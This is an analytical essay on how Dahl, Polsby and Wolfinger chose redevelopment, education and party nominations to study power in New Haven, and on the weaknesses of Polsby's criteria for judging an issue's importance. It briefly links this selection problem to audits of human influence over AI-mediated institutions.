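# How Dahl, Polsby and Wolfinger chose three issues to study power in New Haven, and what the choice means for audits of human influence over AI-mediated institutions

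## The New Haven study and why it had to choose issues

In the late 1950s Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale University, and two graduate students, Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, studied who held power in New Haven, Connecticut. They reconstructed how particular public decisions had been made in three fields: urban redevelopment, public education and the nomination of party candidates. Dahl concluded that no single elite ran New Haven. Different people led in different fields, and the mayor, Richard Lee, brought many of them together. The study became the best-known case for pluralism, the view that different groups lead in different areas of public life. Its critics have long argued that studying other fields would have led to a different conclusion. The same worry applies to any audit of how much influence people keep over AI-mediated institutions, meaning organizations in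 which AI systems prepare, make or carry out a substantial share of the decisions. Auditors can't examine every decision, so their findings could also depend on which ones they choose.

### Atlanta, and two ways to look for power

Dahl was answering Floyd Hunter, who had a background in sociology and social work and published *Community Power Structure*, a study of Atlanta, in 1953. Hunter used the reputational method, asking informants who the powerful people were and building his account of the city from their answers. He concluded that a fairly small set of business leaders dominated Atlanta. *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopedia article on the dispute that followed, describes him as finding that business could use its money and organizations to set a city's agenda, determining which policies it pursued.

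Dahl granted that the thesis was persuasive. In *Who Governs?* (1961), his book on the New Haven study, he observed that one would expect a social and economic elite to rule where wealth, status and knowledge are so unequal. He objected to the evidence, because a reputation for power is somebody's opinion. A banker reputed to be powerful may lack the time to form a view of a slum-clearance plan, and two bankers may want opposite things from it.

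The New Haven team used the decisional method, which means reconstructing actual decisions and finding out who prevailed. Dahl credited a person with direct influence when that person successfully initiated or vetoed a policy proposal. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, counts six working measures of influence in Dahl's book and complains that critics attacked this one and paid little attention to the other five.

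One exchange from the fieldwork shows how the methods differed. Harold Grabino, a Yale-trained lawyer at the city's Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done in New Haven without the First New Haven National Bank, which he put at the top of the power structure. When the assistant asked why, Grabino suggested the bank's control of investment money, then took that back and told him to look at who sat on the board. The assistant ended his notes by remarking that this sounded like a quote from Hunter. G. William Domhoff prints the passage in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a long rebuttal of the study, and he thinks the team dismissed good testimony.

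A reputational researcher would count Grabino's remark as a finding, but a decisional researcher would treat it as a lead and still need a proposal that the bank had started or stopped. Grabino did offer one. The city planned to lease out the land in a redevelopment project called South Central, but the bank wanted to own its site, and Grabino expected the bank to get it. This is the kind of evidence Dahl asked for, but it concerns one parcel and falls well short of showing a secret cabal of businessmen. Dahl wrote that none of his fifty prominent interviewees had even hinted at such a cabal.

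The decisional method does not guarantee a pluralist answer. Edward Banfield reconstructed decisions in Chicago in the same decade, using much the same rules, and found that corporate executives were prime movers. If the method leaves the result open, the result depends a good deal on which decisions a researcher studies.

### The city and the three authors

New Haven had about 160,000 people in 1960. Dahl liked it as a site because its two parties competed hard, which made it easier to compare with national politics than most American cities were. Its wealth and income were also unequal. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property in the city. The median family income in 1949 was about $2,700, and more than one family in five lived on less than $1,000. Yet most adults could vote, and officials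 generally counted the votes honestly. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl wanted to find out who governs a city where most adults can vote but wealth and income are so unequal.

The three men divided the writing. Dahl wrote *Who Governs?*. Polsby wrote a companion volume, *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), which criticized the evidence in earlier studies of elite rule and set out rules for better research. Wolfinger, who had observed Lee and his chief lieutenants first-hand, wrote *The Politics of Progress*. It was published in the early 1970s, but the exact date is unsettled. Wolfinger cited it as a 1972 book in his December 1971 article, *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, but that can only have been the expected date.

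### Why the team could not study everything

Two things push a decisional researcher into choosing issues, one to do with what power is and one to do with money.

Power always has a *scope*, the range of matters over which a person or group has it. In *Comment*, a reply to Wolfinger's article, Frederick Frey (1971) says that any statement about power must specify at least who influences, who is influenced, what the influencer does, how the other person changes as a result, and the setting. Frey treats the resulting change as the scope. On this view, "The mayor is powerful" is incomplete because it leaves out what the mayor has power over. A reputational researcher can leave out the scope, because informants will readily name powerful people without it, but a researcher who reconstructs decisions has to include it, because every decision is about a particular matter.

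The other reason to choose issues was the work each one required. Frey thought reconstruction had many advantages, but he noted that it takes so much time and skilled labor that a study can cover very few issues. He said much the same of direct observation, and he proposed that researchers compare techniques by how many scopes, and what kinds, they can examine with given resources. The reputational method does well by that test because researchers can cover another issue by asking the same informants another question. Dahl's team would have needed more interviews and more documents for each additional issue. Even with three issues, the investigation took several years.

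The New Haven researchers needed more than one field because one of their guiding questions was whether the same people make different kinds of decisions, which nobody can answer from the schools alone. Dahl found that leaders differed from field to field, and the more they differ, the more it matters which fields are studied. Had a single clique run everything, he could have learned a lot about the other fields by studying one. But if leaders differ, a researcher who knows who leads in education still knows little about who leads in policing or taxation, and three fields leave most of the city's business unexamined.

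### Choosing areas, and choosing decisions within them

The New Haven team first chose three *issue-areas*, fields of public decisions that they studied as units: redevelopment, education and nominations. Dahl expected these to cover a wide variety of interests and participants. Within each area, the team then chose *key decisions*, the ones they judged important enough to serve as evidence of who held power, and set aside the routine ones.

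The choice of issue areas determines who can appear in the study. School politics involves school board members, teachers and parents, while nominations involve party chairmen. People who put all their effort into influencing downtown property assessments, for example, will not appear in a study that doesn't look at assessments.

The choice of decisions determines how much of each person's activity becomes visible. In public education, the team worked from eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959. With so few, replacing a single appointment with a budget fight could change the ranking of leaders. Frey's warning that an issue-area usually contains many scopes applies here too. Hiring an administrator, setting teachers' pay and siting a new high school all count as education, but someone who prevails on one of them may have no influence on the next.

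The dates of the cases are also part of this selection, though they are easy to overlook. Lee was first elected mayor in 1953 and served until the end of 1969, so the education cases come almost entirely from his time. Dahl reported that the pattern of leadership changed once Lee took office, so researchers who stopped in 1953 would have found a different pattern.

Mistakes in the two selections need different corrections. A researcher who doubts the eight education decisions can study eight more and get a firmer view of education. But if the areas left out differ systematically from the three in the study, the result is *selection bias*, a gap between the cases examined and the cases the conclusion covers, and adding more education decisions will not correct it.

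### The Notables and the main finding

Dahl drew up two lists of the elite to test the claim that they ruled New Haven. His 238 *Economic Notables* were the heads of corporations with property among the city's fifty highest assessments, the owners of property assessed at $250,000 or more, people who sat on the boards of at least three sizable local firms, and all directors of New Haven banks. His 231 *Social Notables* came from families who had attended the debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959.

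Only 24 people were on both lists, and Wolfinger later used that number against critics who wrote as if the two groups were one. Domhoff defined the groups differently and found much more overlap. His upper class was the roughly 1,350 families who belonged to any of three social clubs, and he defined the business community by shared directorships among firms with at least $1 million in assets. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in that network, 56 percent belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 board members of the First New Haven National Bank.

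Some of the gap is due to size, since a list of 1,350 families will overlap more with any other group than a list of 231. Dahl's list may still have been too small, because a guest list from three evenings is a thin measure of an upper class. Domhoff's use of clubs has support from Hollingshead and Redlich's 1958 study of class in New Haven, which treated club membership as the best single sign of a family's standing. For the question of who governs, though, the overlap matters less than whether people on either list led in the decisions.

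Dahl considered five ways in which a city's leaders might coordinate their policies. Economic Notables might settle matters in private, as others had reported from Atlanta. An elected executive might hold together a "grand coalition of coalitions." Several chieftains might bargain on roughly equal terms. Each issue-area might have its own petty rulers, who respected one another's territory. Or those rulers might fight over territory.

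Dahl rejected private rule by the Notables but found all of the other patterns, at different times or in different areas. Few Notables were among the leaders, and most leaders in one issue-area did not lead in another. Businessmen could often block a proposal that directly hurt them but seldom initiated one. Before 1953 the areas had run as separate domains. After a brief period of bargaining among chieftains, Lee built what Dahl called an *executive-centered coalition*, in which the mayor holds together leaders from several issue-areas. Party nominations remained outside this coalition, and rivals fought over them. Only a handful of people in any area had much direct influence, but voters had considerable indirect influence because elected leaders regularly considered what they would accept.

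Lee is central to this account. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book in the *New Leader*, identified him as the common link among specialists who otherwise kept to their own fields. Clarence Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reads the pluralist story as one in which the danger to a city is immobility, because resources are so scattered that nobody can get anything large done, and a skillful mayor like Lee is the remedy. On that reading, a city can have one very prominent leader and still be pluralist, as long as he has to keep winning elections and keep his coalition together.

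At the end of the historical chapters of *Who Governs?*, Dahl wrote flatly that an elite no longer rules New Haven. Later in the book, after working through the decisions, he claimed only that his hypotheses seemed to fit the way New Haven made decisions, "at least in the three issue-areas" he had examined.

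## The reasons Dahl and his colleagues gave for the three areas

Dahl justified the choice briefly in *Who Governs?*, as he turned from the city's history to the influence of its Notables in the 1950s. Nominations, he wrote, determine who will hold public office. New Haven's redevelopment program was the largest in the country, measured by its present and potential cost. Public education was important in itself and the costliest item in the city's budget. He thought it reasonable to expect that what the Notables did in these three areas would show their relative influence over public officials.

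The case for studying nominations is stronger than Dahl's one clause suggests. By the 1950s wealthy men rarely held the highest offices in American cities, so anyone who believed that they ruled had to believe that they ruled covertly, through the officeholders. To do that, they would have had to get their agents onto the ballot through the parties' nominations. Dahl made the point about covert rule in a later chapter, but he didn't connect it there to his choice of nominations.

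Dahl's claim about the largest redevelopment program makes most sense per resident, since a city of New Haven's size could hardly have outspent New York in total. Wolfinger cites strong evidence for the claim on that measure. Robert Alford and Michael Aiken calculated that New Haven's program in 1966 came to $790.25 a head, nearly fifteen times the average of $53.51 for all cities. The figure comes from several years after the fieldwork, but Dahl had counted potential cost too. Whoever got redevelopment moving in New Haven had also done something that many cities failed to do. At the end of 1963, fourteen years after the federal renewal program began, 29 percent of cities with between 100,000 and 250,000 people still had no project in its execution phase.

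Dahl measured the cost of the schools by their share of the city's own budget, whereas federal grants generally paid two-thirds of the net cost of a renewal project. A large property owner could therefore gain from redevelopment funded largely by the federal government, but had reason as a taxpayer to watch school spending. One of the main disputes over the study was whether that reason was enough to make the Notables care about the schools, or about nominations.

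### How the inference works

Dahl moved quickly from the importance of the three areas to what they would reveal about the Notables. The argument needs at least these steps:

1. Nominations, redevelopment and education are among the most important matters that New Haven's officials decide.
2. A group with much influence over officials uses it on the city's most important matters.
3. People who use influence on a matter take part in it in ways that interviews and documents can reveal.
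4. So if the Notables have much influence over officials, researchers will find them taking part, and often prevailing, in these three areas.

The team found few Notables among the leaders and concluded that the Notables' direct influence was limited. Dahl said that the areas were important and stated the expectation in step 4. Premises 2 and 3 are a reconstruction of what he needs to get from the first claim to the second.

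The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Cost shows how much an issue matters to the city, which may differ from how much it matters to the Notables. For example, a group of property owners could be able to get any tax assessment they liked but have no opinion about the next school superintendent. They would have a great deal of influence over officials, and a study of education would miss it, however large the school budget was.

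The pluralists can fairly reply that the theory they were attacking itself implies premise 2. If an elite *rules* New Haven, it settles the city's major questions. A group that let others choose the mayor, run the largest program and spend the largest part of the budget would not be ruling the city, even if the assessor did it favors. This reply works against the claim that the Notables ruled, but it is a weaker defense of Dahl's own sentence, which was about their *relative influence*. Owners who always got their way on assessments would have more influence than most people in New Haven, even if they fell far short of ruling it.

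Dahl's account of voters shows a weakness in premise 3, because the indirect influence he credited them with does not require them to take part in decisions. If a mayor can anticipate what voters will want, he can also anticipate what a banker will want, and the banker's influence will not show up as participation. A researcher close enough to the mayor might still notice it. Wolfinger learned of Lee's constant concern with the next election by observing him closely, and an observer in that position could also have noticed any constant concern with the banks.

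### The test Dahl set in 1958

Three years before the book appeared, Dahl published *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, an article about what evidence would show that an elite rules. In it he criticized Hunter and the sociologist C. Wright Mills, whose *The Power Elite* (1956) described a small group at the top of American national life. Dahl called it astounding that neither man had seriously tried to examine "an array of specific cases." Domhoff complains that Dahl dismissed both men summarily. But Dahl also said what they should have done, and even Newton, in *A Critique of the Pluralist Model*, calls the article important.

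Dahl defined a ruling elite as a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when people differ over key political issues. A strict test of whether one exists has three conditions. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group. There must be a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences run against those of any other likely group. Its preferences must regularly prevail in those cases.

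Dahl made actual disagreement between groups a minimum requirement for a key issue. If bankers, the mayor and the voters all want a new bridge, it gets built whoever is in charge, so its construction doesn't show which of them has power. The requirement was fair to elite theorists, because Mills had himself described the powerful as people who can realize their will even when others resist. Wolfinger remarks that this closely resembles Dahl's own definition of power.

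A case from Seattle illustrates the test. Delbert Miller used the reputational method there and identified a power structure of big businessmen. He reported that the most important issue decided during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped employers and unions from making union membership a condition of a job. Most of the men he had identified as influential favored the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it was defeated. Wolfinger cited the episode to argue that a reputation for power is not the same as power. The episode has most of what Dahl asked for: a defined group, a decision that the researcher himself ranked as most important, a known preference, and an outcome that went against it. But it is only one case, and Dahl asked for a fair sample of decisions.

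Dahl wanted to settle in advance what would count as evidence, partly because the theory of a ruling elite is so easy to protect from contrary findings. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that a hidden group stands behind them. If that group turns out not to rule either, the believer can suggest another group behind it, and so on indefinitely. A theorist who has agreed beforehand which decisions count can't do this.

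Dahl also considered the possibility that an elite shapes opinion so thoroughly that no open conflict occurs. If the agreement were permanent and complete, he answered, nobody could tell the rulers from the ruled. If it were anything less, one group would sometimes initiate or veto ideas while others merely responded, and researchers would have to look at concrete decisions to find those moments. This is a fair reply to the claim that manipulation is undetectable, but it doesn't help a researcher decide which decisions to look at, and a team that studies three fields may have missed those moments.

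### Are three large areas a fair sample?

The lists of Notables met the first condition because they named definite people, though critics disputed whether they named the right ones. The size of the three areas helps meet the requirement that the decisions be key ones. Choosing cases by budget also makes it harder to rig the result, because the researcher can look up what a program costs before knowing who prevailed in it. Someone who picked cases by asking where business had lost could make any city look pluralist.

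Dahl's test requires the elite's preferences to run against those of the other likely groups, and a program's size does not guarantee that kind of conflict. A pluralist could argue that size makes conflict likely, since large programs attract many claimants and usually hurt somebody, as redevelopment certainly did. But on Domhoff's account, the New Haven Chamber of Commerce fully supported the renewal program, while low-income residents bore the damage. If so, the program produced plenty of conflict, but little of it was between business and the mayor. When both want the same project and residents lose, researchers can't tell from the outcome whether the mayor or business was in charge.

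The highway that Domhoff describes on the edge of downtown has the same ambiguity. State highway officials thought it was unnecessary and opposed it, but New Haven's leaders got the state to pay for it. The dispute had a clear winner, but the winning side included both the city government and downtown business, and a dispute between those two would be more useful. The First New Haven National Bank's wish to own its site rather than lease it is closer to what Dahl's test requires, though much less money was at stake than in the program as a whole.

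To apply the 1958 test fully, Dahl would have needed to list key decisions, establish what the Notables and other groups wanted in each, keep those where the Notables wanted something different from the other groups, and count how often the Notables won. Choosing three areas by importance is a sensible way to begin such a list, but the areas are not the sample that the article called for. A *fair* sample also requires some reason to think that the cases on the list resemble those left off it, and the cost of a program doesn't provide one.

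### Redevelopment as the hard case

A better reason than cost for choosing redevelopment is that if businessmen ruled anything in New Haven, they should have ruled the program that took, cleared and resold the land around their own buildings. They had an obvious stake in it, and they had money, property and knowledge of the real-estate market. If they did not control redevelopment, it is hard to believe that they controlled matters where they had less to gain. Political scientists call this a most-likely case, meaning one where conditions favor a theory so much that its failure is strong evidence against it.

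This argument is a reconstruction, since Dahl's stated reason for choosing redevelopment was its size. But much of the supporting material is in the pluralists' own writing. According to *Who Governs?*, the city's fifty largest property owners included sixteen manufacturers, nine retail and wholesale firms, six privately owned utilities and five banks. Only about a third of the Notables lived in the city, but Wolfinger pointed out that the Economic Notables' property gave them a stake in its politics wherever they lived. A downtown store owner who lived in the suburbs might ignore much of what City Hall did, but he could hardly ignore a plan to demolish the block next to his store.

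The argument works only if business had the motive and the means to take control of the renewal program but did not. Dahl believed business had not taken control, because the mayor and his aides started the program and then persuaded business to accept it. Domhoff disputes this, citing archives that show a Yale trustee lobbying the federal government for renewal money. Even if Dahl was right about who started the program, businessmen who expected to gain from it had little reason to take it over. Their stake was very large, but it would have given them a reason to fight only if someone had threatened it. A plan that hurt downtown owners, and that the mayor carried out over their objections, would have been a much harder test of business power.

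The same reasoning limits what a critic can prove from redevelopment, because that is where the theory that business ruled New Haven is most likely to hold. If Domhoff is right about every decision in the program, he has shown that business had great power over downtown land. That would refute Dahl's account of redevelopment, but it would leave open who ran the schools and the parties. To show that business ruled New Haven, a critic would also need evidence from areas less favorable to the theory.

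### What three unlike areas add

In the 1958 article, Dahl warned against inferring general power from power over a single scope, and he used New Haven as his example. He wrote that careless questions could easily make the city appear to have a unified elite, because small groups made many of its key decisions, though different groups ran redevelopment, education and the parties. By then he had evidently chosen the three areas and already had a rough idea of his answer.

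Using unlike areas makes that answer more informative. Three construction programs would probably involve the same contractors, lenders and officials, so finding the same leaders in all of them would reveal little about the rest of the city. Nominations, schools and land clearance require different skills and kinds of support. If one group led in all three, the most likely explanation would be that its power was general.

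Dahl's history of the city shows that the comparison could have had a different result. According to *Who Governs?*, before 1840 a tiny group of patricians combined the highest social standing, education and wealth with the leading positions in religion, business and public life. Dahl called this pattern *cumulative inequality*, meaning that a person well off in one resource is usually well off in the others. Researchers who studied three unlike areas in 1820 should have found the same families leading in each. By the 1950s, he thought, the city had *dispersed inequalities*. Industrialists had the money, the old families kept their social standing, and politicians from immigrant backgrounds were popular with voters, which brought them office and control of city jobs. If different groups hold different resources, different people should lead in areas that depend on different resources, and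 studying three unlike areas tests that prediction.

Studying three areas also let Dahl ask more than whether the same people led in each. He wanted to know which social strata the leaders in each area came from, whether these were the same strata, how far the leaders agreed on objectives, and how they settled their disagreements. A simple check for overlapping names could miss an elite that sent one member into redevelopment and another into education. By asking about strata and objectives, Dahl could in principle detect such a division of labor.

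Studying three areas, however varied, would reveal a group that led in every field of New Haven's public business, but could easily miss one that was very powerful in only a few. If a group led in half the fields, three picked at random would include none of those one time in eight. If it led in a fifth of them, this would happen about half the time. Dahl's team did not pick at random, so these figures don't measure the chance that it made a mistake.

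### Polsby's rule and Wolfinger's defense

Polsby wrote in his 1960 article *How to Study Community Power* that researchers should select in advance issues that are "generally agreed to be significant." They could then test what he called stratification theory, the view that a community's upper class runs its affairs. The theory would survive if that class prevailed on those issues, but if other people prevailed, its defenders could not easily object that the issues were trivial.

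Choosing the issues in advance is good practice because, as Dahl had argued two years earlier, neither side can then change the evidence after seeing the result. General agreement that an issue matters is a weaker basis for choosing it. Polsby and Dahl had criticized Hunter for treating opinions about who was powerful as evidence of power, but a researcher who follows Polsby's rule also relies on opinions, in this case about which issues matter. The people consulted may all overlook the same issue, such as a quiet arrangement over property assessments that could be worth a great deal to a few owners.

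Dahl's reasons are easier to check than Polsby's rule, since anyone can look up the size of a budget. In his 1963 book, Polsby went beyond general agreement and gave explicit criteria for judging an issue's importance.

Wolfinger defended the study a decade later against Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, political scientists who argued that power also works by keeping issues out of politics. He cited Polsby's criteria, the Notables' stake in city property and the size of the renewal program. He also criticized the selection in his opponents' book on Baltimore, *Power and Poverty*, where James Taylor's appendix on the key actors in the city's anti-poverty politics left out unions, political machines, civil rights groups and neighborhood organizations without explanation. Wolfinger was right that critics of pluralism also make choices that need explaining, but the gap in the Baltimore study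 doesn't show that New Haven's three areas were well chosen.

### Important, varied and representative

Calling the areas *important*, *varied* or *representative* supports a different conclusion in each case, though the defense of the three areas seems stronger if the words mean the same thing. An area is important if its decisions have large consequences. A set of areas is varied if the areas involve different interests, participants and resources. The set is representative if the pattern of power within it resembles the pattern across all the decisions that the conclusion covers.

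Dahl said that the three areas were important and that he expected them to involve many kinds of interests and participants. He did not show that they were representative, and the reasons he gave could not have shown it. The most expensive programs may also attract the most publicity and the closest attention from elected officials. If business influence is greatest where few people are watching, choosing areas by cost would make business look weaker than it was.

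Dahl did not need representative areas to refute the claim that a single elite settled all of New Haven's major questions. A few major areas in which that elite did not settle the questions would be enough, provided that he was right about who led in them. He would need representative areas to draw a conclusion about how influence was distributed across the city as a whole.

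## Polsby's criteria of importance and what they leave open

Polsby proposed four criteria for judging how important an issue is in *Community Power and Political Theory*, which he published in 1963 and revised in 1980. A researcher should ask:

1. how many people the outcome affects;
2. how many kinds of community resources the outcome distributes;
3. how much of those resources it distributes;
4. how drastically it changes who already has what.

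Resources here include more than money. A school decision can distribute jobs, building contracts and knowledge, and a renewal plan can distribute land, housing and business sites. The criteria can also conflict. A small rise in the price of water affects everyone but moves little money, while a large contract may benefit one builder. Renewing last year's school budget distributes a great deal but changes almost nothing, so it ranks high on the third criterion and low on the fourth.

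### Other ways to pick issues

Few people had treated the choice of issues as a separate problem. Frey knew of no explicit discussion of it before Polsby's book.

A researcher who doesn't want to score issues for importance can ask residents which issues matter, as in Polsby's 1960 rule, or draw decisions at random. A random draw keeps the researcher's preferences out of the choice, but it requires a full list of decisions, and council minutes would leave out much of what parties, agencies and school boards decided. Most of the decisions drawn would also be trivial. If a city made 1,000 decisions in a year and ten were major, a random draw of eight, the number the New Haven team used for education, would include a major one only about 8 percent of the time.

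A researcher can also choose issues that others have already documented well, but this can bias the result. *Policy-making in Postwar Britain* (1974) tested elitist and pluralist hypotheses on twenty national issues. The eight with good case histories averaged 35 involvements by organizations, against 27 for the other twelve. Good histories may record more of the organizations that took part, or historians may prefer disputes that draw in many groups. Either way, someone who studied only those eight issues would find more involvement by organizations, which would make policy-making look more pluralist.

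Polsby's criteria are instead about consequences, which a researcher can look for even if no resident mentions them and no historian has written about them.

### Ranking five New Haven issues

Suppose a team in the late 1950s had to choose among redevelopment, education, party nominations, a citywide property tax reassessment, and a small zoning dispute over whether a shop may open on a residential street. The ranks below are rough, illustrative judgments about direct effects only, with 1 the highest. They don't come from Dahl's team.

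| Issue | People affected | Kinds of resources | Amount of resources | Change in who has what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redevelopment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Property-tax reassessment | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Party nominations | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Small zoning dispute | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The reassessment ranks first by number of people affected because it could change nearly every property-tax bill in the city. The figures in *Who Governs?* imply that New Haven had more than 80,000 taxpayers in 1957, and landlords can pass a tax increase on to tenants. The reassessment ranks last by number of kinds of resources involved because it moves only money.

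The amount of money could still be substantial. If a reassessment raised the valuations of the city's fifty largest owners by 10 percent, left everyone else's alone and brought in the same total revenue, their share of the tax would rise from about 33.3 to 35.5 percent, and everyone else's bills would fall by about 3 percent. Changes of this size were probably possible, because assessments averaged 49.2 percent of the sale price for property sold in 1957, and the percentage could have varied widely from one building to the next.

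Redevelopment ranks first by the criterion of amount. Wolfinger cites a per-head figure for 1966 that would come to about $126 million for the whole city and that put New Haven more than eight standard deviations above the average city. But a team that counted only the city's own money might rank education first, because federal grants covered much of the cost of redevelopment.

One issue clearly outranks another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. By that rule, redevelopment and education each outrank both nominations and the zoning dispute, which settles four of the ten possible pairs. In the other six, each issue beats the other on at least one criterion. Redevelopment beats the reassessment on three criteria, for example, but the reassessment affects more people. Polsby's list has no rule for weighing one criterion against another. Mathematicians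 call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a *partial order*.

To fill the gaps, the team has to weight the criteria. Suppose it gives five points for first place, four for second and so on down to one for fifth, and counts the criteria equally. Redevelopment then gets 18 points, education 15, the reassessment 13, nominations 8 and the zoning dispute 6. If the number of people affected counts four times as much as each other criterion, the reassessment comes first with 28 points, and redevelopment and education tie at 27. If the team instead ignores the number of kinds of resources and counts the other three criteria equally, the reassessment passes education by 12 points to 11.

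None of these weightings is absurd, and the best one may depend on the purpose of the study. According to *Power in New Haven* (1972), a critical rereading of *Who Governs?*, Dahl had similarly conceded that researchers could sometimes consider comparable decisions together, by standards of comparability that depended on their subject. If the weights also depend on the subject, two careful teams could apply Polsby's criteria and choose different areas to study.

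The points also don't show how far apart the issues are. Redevelopment may have moved hundreds of times as much money as a zoning dispute, but it gets only three more points for amount. The issues differ in scope too, since education is a field with many decisions over several years, while the reassessment is a single event. It would be fairer to compare education with taxation, or the appointment of a school superintendent with the reassessment.

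### Nominations and what officeholders do later

Nominations score low in the table because a nomination by itself distributes very little. One person gets a place on the ballot, and some party workers gain or lose standing. The nomination becomes important later, if that person wins and gains the legal authority, control over city jobs and influence over other decisions that come with office.

Suppose the team credits the nomination for mayor with everything that the winner then does. The nomination now ranks first on all four criteria, because a mayor can affect redevelopment, schools and taxes. The other four issues stay in the same order. If the criteria count equally, nominations score 20 points, redevelopment 14, education 11, the reassessment 10 and the zoning dispute 5. The top three are now Dahl's three areas, whereas they were redevelopment, education and the reassessment when the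 team counted only direct effects. The two rankings use the same facts about New Haven and differ only in how far the researcher follows the consequences of a nomination.

Those consequences are part of a nomination's importance, since parties fight over nominations because of them. But a nomination shouldn't be credited with everything the mayor does, because it changes the city only to the extent that the winner acts differently from whoever would otherwise have held the office. If two rivals for a party's nomination would have run the same renewal program, the choice between them had no effect on renewal. A team that attributed the mayor's spending to nominations would also count each renewal dollar twice, once under nominations and once under redevelopment.

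The other issues have later effects too. A new tax valuation may lead a firm to build or to leave, and the schools help determine who can run for office twenty years later. A team that traces the later effects of nominations but only the direct effects of other issues biases its comparison toward nominations.

### More criteria and no threshold

Andrew McFarland, another political scientist, suggested four more criteria in *Power and Leadership in Pluralist Systems* (1969), which brings the total to eight. A longer list can capture more of what makes an issue important, but it also makes clear rankings rarer, because one issue clearly outranks another only if it ranks at least as high on every criterion. If rankings on the different criteria were independent and there were no ties, one issue in a pair would beat the other on all four of Polsby's criteria one time in eight, and on all eight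 criteria one time in 128.

In practice, the criteria are usually correlated, since expensive programs tend to affect many people. Clear rankings should therefore be more common than in these figures. But when each of two issues ranks higher on at least one criterion, adding more criteria can't settle which issue is more important, so the researcher has to weight them.

Neither Polsby nor McFarland gave a threshold above which an issue counts as important. Critics of pluralism noticed this, and so did Wolfinger, in a footnote to his 1971 defense of the New Haven research. The omission matters because a team has to decide when to stop adding areas. With the equal-weight scores for direct effects, a cutoff of 14 points would admit two issues, 12 would admit three, and 7 would admit four. A team with no cutoff and enough money for three areas will probably study three. Its readers then can't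 tell whether it left out the fourth area because the area was unimportant or because the team lacked the money to study it.

Other scholars also saw that the problem was unresolved. In a paper on the concept of power, the sociologist Terry Clark offered a checklist of fifteen dimensions for power studies, including the scope and importance of issue areas. Commenting on the paper, the political scientist David Olson listed issue selection among the questions that students of community leadership had relatively neglected.

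### Whether the criteria came after the choice

The team had settled on its areas by 1958, about five years before Polsby published his criteria. The dates alone don't prove that he developed the criteria after the areas were chosen, because he may have had them in mind for years. He was publishing on method by 1959, when *Three Problems in the Analysis of Community Power* appeared, and he could easily have discussed standards of importance with Dahl and Wolfinger during the fieldwork.

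Still, the evidence suggests that the team did not use these four criteria to choose its areas. Polsby's 1960 rule of general agreement was a different standard. Dahl's main reason for choosing redevelopment and education, their cost, matches only the third criterion, and his reason for choosing nominations matches none of the four directly. If the team had used the full list, Dahl would probably have mentioned the number of people affected or the degree of change, but he gave neither as a reason.

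Another small clue is that Frey thanked Polsby for comments on the essay, so Polsby had a chance to point out any discussion of the problem earlier than his 1963 book.

None of this implies bad faith, since researchers often work out their rules while doing the research. But it limits how well the criteria can justify the choice of issues in New Haven. A team that fixes its criteria first may have to drop an area it likes or add one it hadn't considered. Criteria written down afterward can show only that the choice was defensible, and because Polsby left the weights open, many other choices would be too. Dahl gave reasons for the areas he chose but did not rank them against areas he left out, so his readers can't tell whether the team considered taxation and rejected it or never considered it.

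### Outcomes that nobody knows yet

Polsby's criteria all concern outcomes, but a researcher who picks issues in advance has to guess them. New Haven's renewal program was still under way when the team studied it. W. L. Miller's book *The Fifteenth Ward and the Great Society* (1966), which *Power in New Haven* cites, says the rebuilding of the city center looked likely to fail in the mid-1960s until Lee persuaded the department store Macy's to open a branch. A researcher scoring redevelopment in 1958 could have looked up its budget but could not have known whether the new downtown would attract shops.

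Even a formal decision doesn't fix the outcome. Stone (2009) argues that policy is what governments implement rather than what they enact, and that it also depends on how official programs fit with citizens' behavior. On this view, a school board that votes for a new curriculum has not yet produced an outcome to score, because much depends on what teachers and pupils do with it.

Failed proposals are a more serious problem. A defeated proposal distributes nothing and leaves everyone with what they had, so it scores close to zero on a literal reading of the criteria. Seattle's defeated right-to-work law would hardly have counted. Leaving out such cases would bias a study of power, because a team that selected only decisions with large visible results would find many successful initiators, such as the mayor, and few successful blockers, such as the businessmen Dahl described.

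A reasonable fix is to compare what would happen if a proposal passed with what would happen if it failed, and apply the criteria to the difference. A defeated law can then count as much as one that passed. But the researcher has to estimate the effects of something that never happened, and people who disagreed about the proposal will often disagree about the estimate.

### Issues that never arose

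The repair works only if someone has made a proposal. Suppose nobody asks for a reassessment because the largest owners like their present valuations and everyone else assumes that asking would be useless. A researcher then has no decision to reconstruct, even though those valuations may be worth a great deal to the owners.

A researcher could still imagine the reassessment and estimate its effects, but countless other proposals were also never made, most of them because nobody wanted them. A proposal to abolish New Haven's public schools would score very high on all four criteria, but its absence is no evidence that anyone kept it out of the city's politics. A researcher can use the criteria to estimate how much a missing proposal would have mattered, but not to determine whether anyone suppressed it.

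Researchers therefore need some other reason to expect an issue. McFarland suggested comparing communities. If cities much like New Haven regularly argued about assessments and New Haven didn't, the difference would need an explanation. Frey proposed first establishing that somebody could be expected to try to exert influence, then looking for the use of power that prevented the attempt. Michael Parenti, who studied Newark, proposed starting from hardships that many people feel but lack the power to turn into issues. Wolfinger doubted that research on suppressed issues could succeed. He thought that much of the necessary data was difficult or impossible to obtain, and that the rest would not support sensible conclusions about who had power.

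Racial integration is a plausible example of an issue that the study's dates and cases would miss. *Power in New Haven* says that Dahl almost totally ignored Black residents, and that most of the important issues that came to a head in the early 1960s concerned their treatment, including busing and a dispute over integrating housing projects. School integration would rank high on Polsby's criteria, since it affects many families and changes who gets which schooling. But a team ranking the school decisions of 1953 to 1959 would have found it only if someone had already forced officials to decide on it. The later disputes don't prove that anyone suppressed these issues earlier, but they give researchers a reason to investigate whether someone did.

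### Criteria that other people can check

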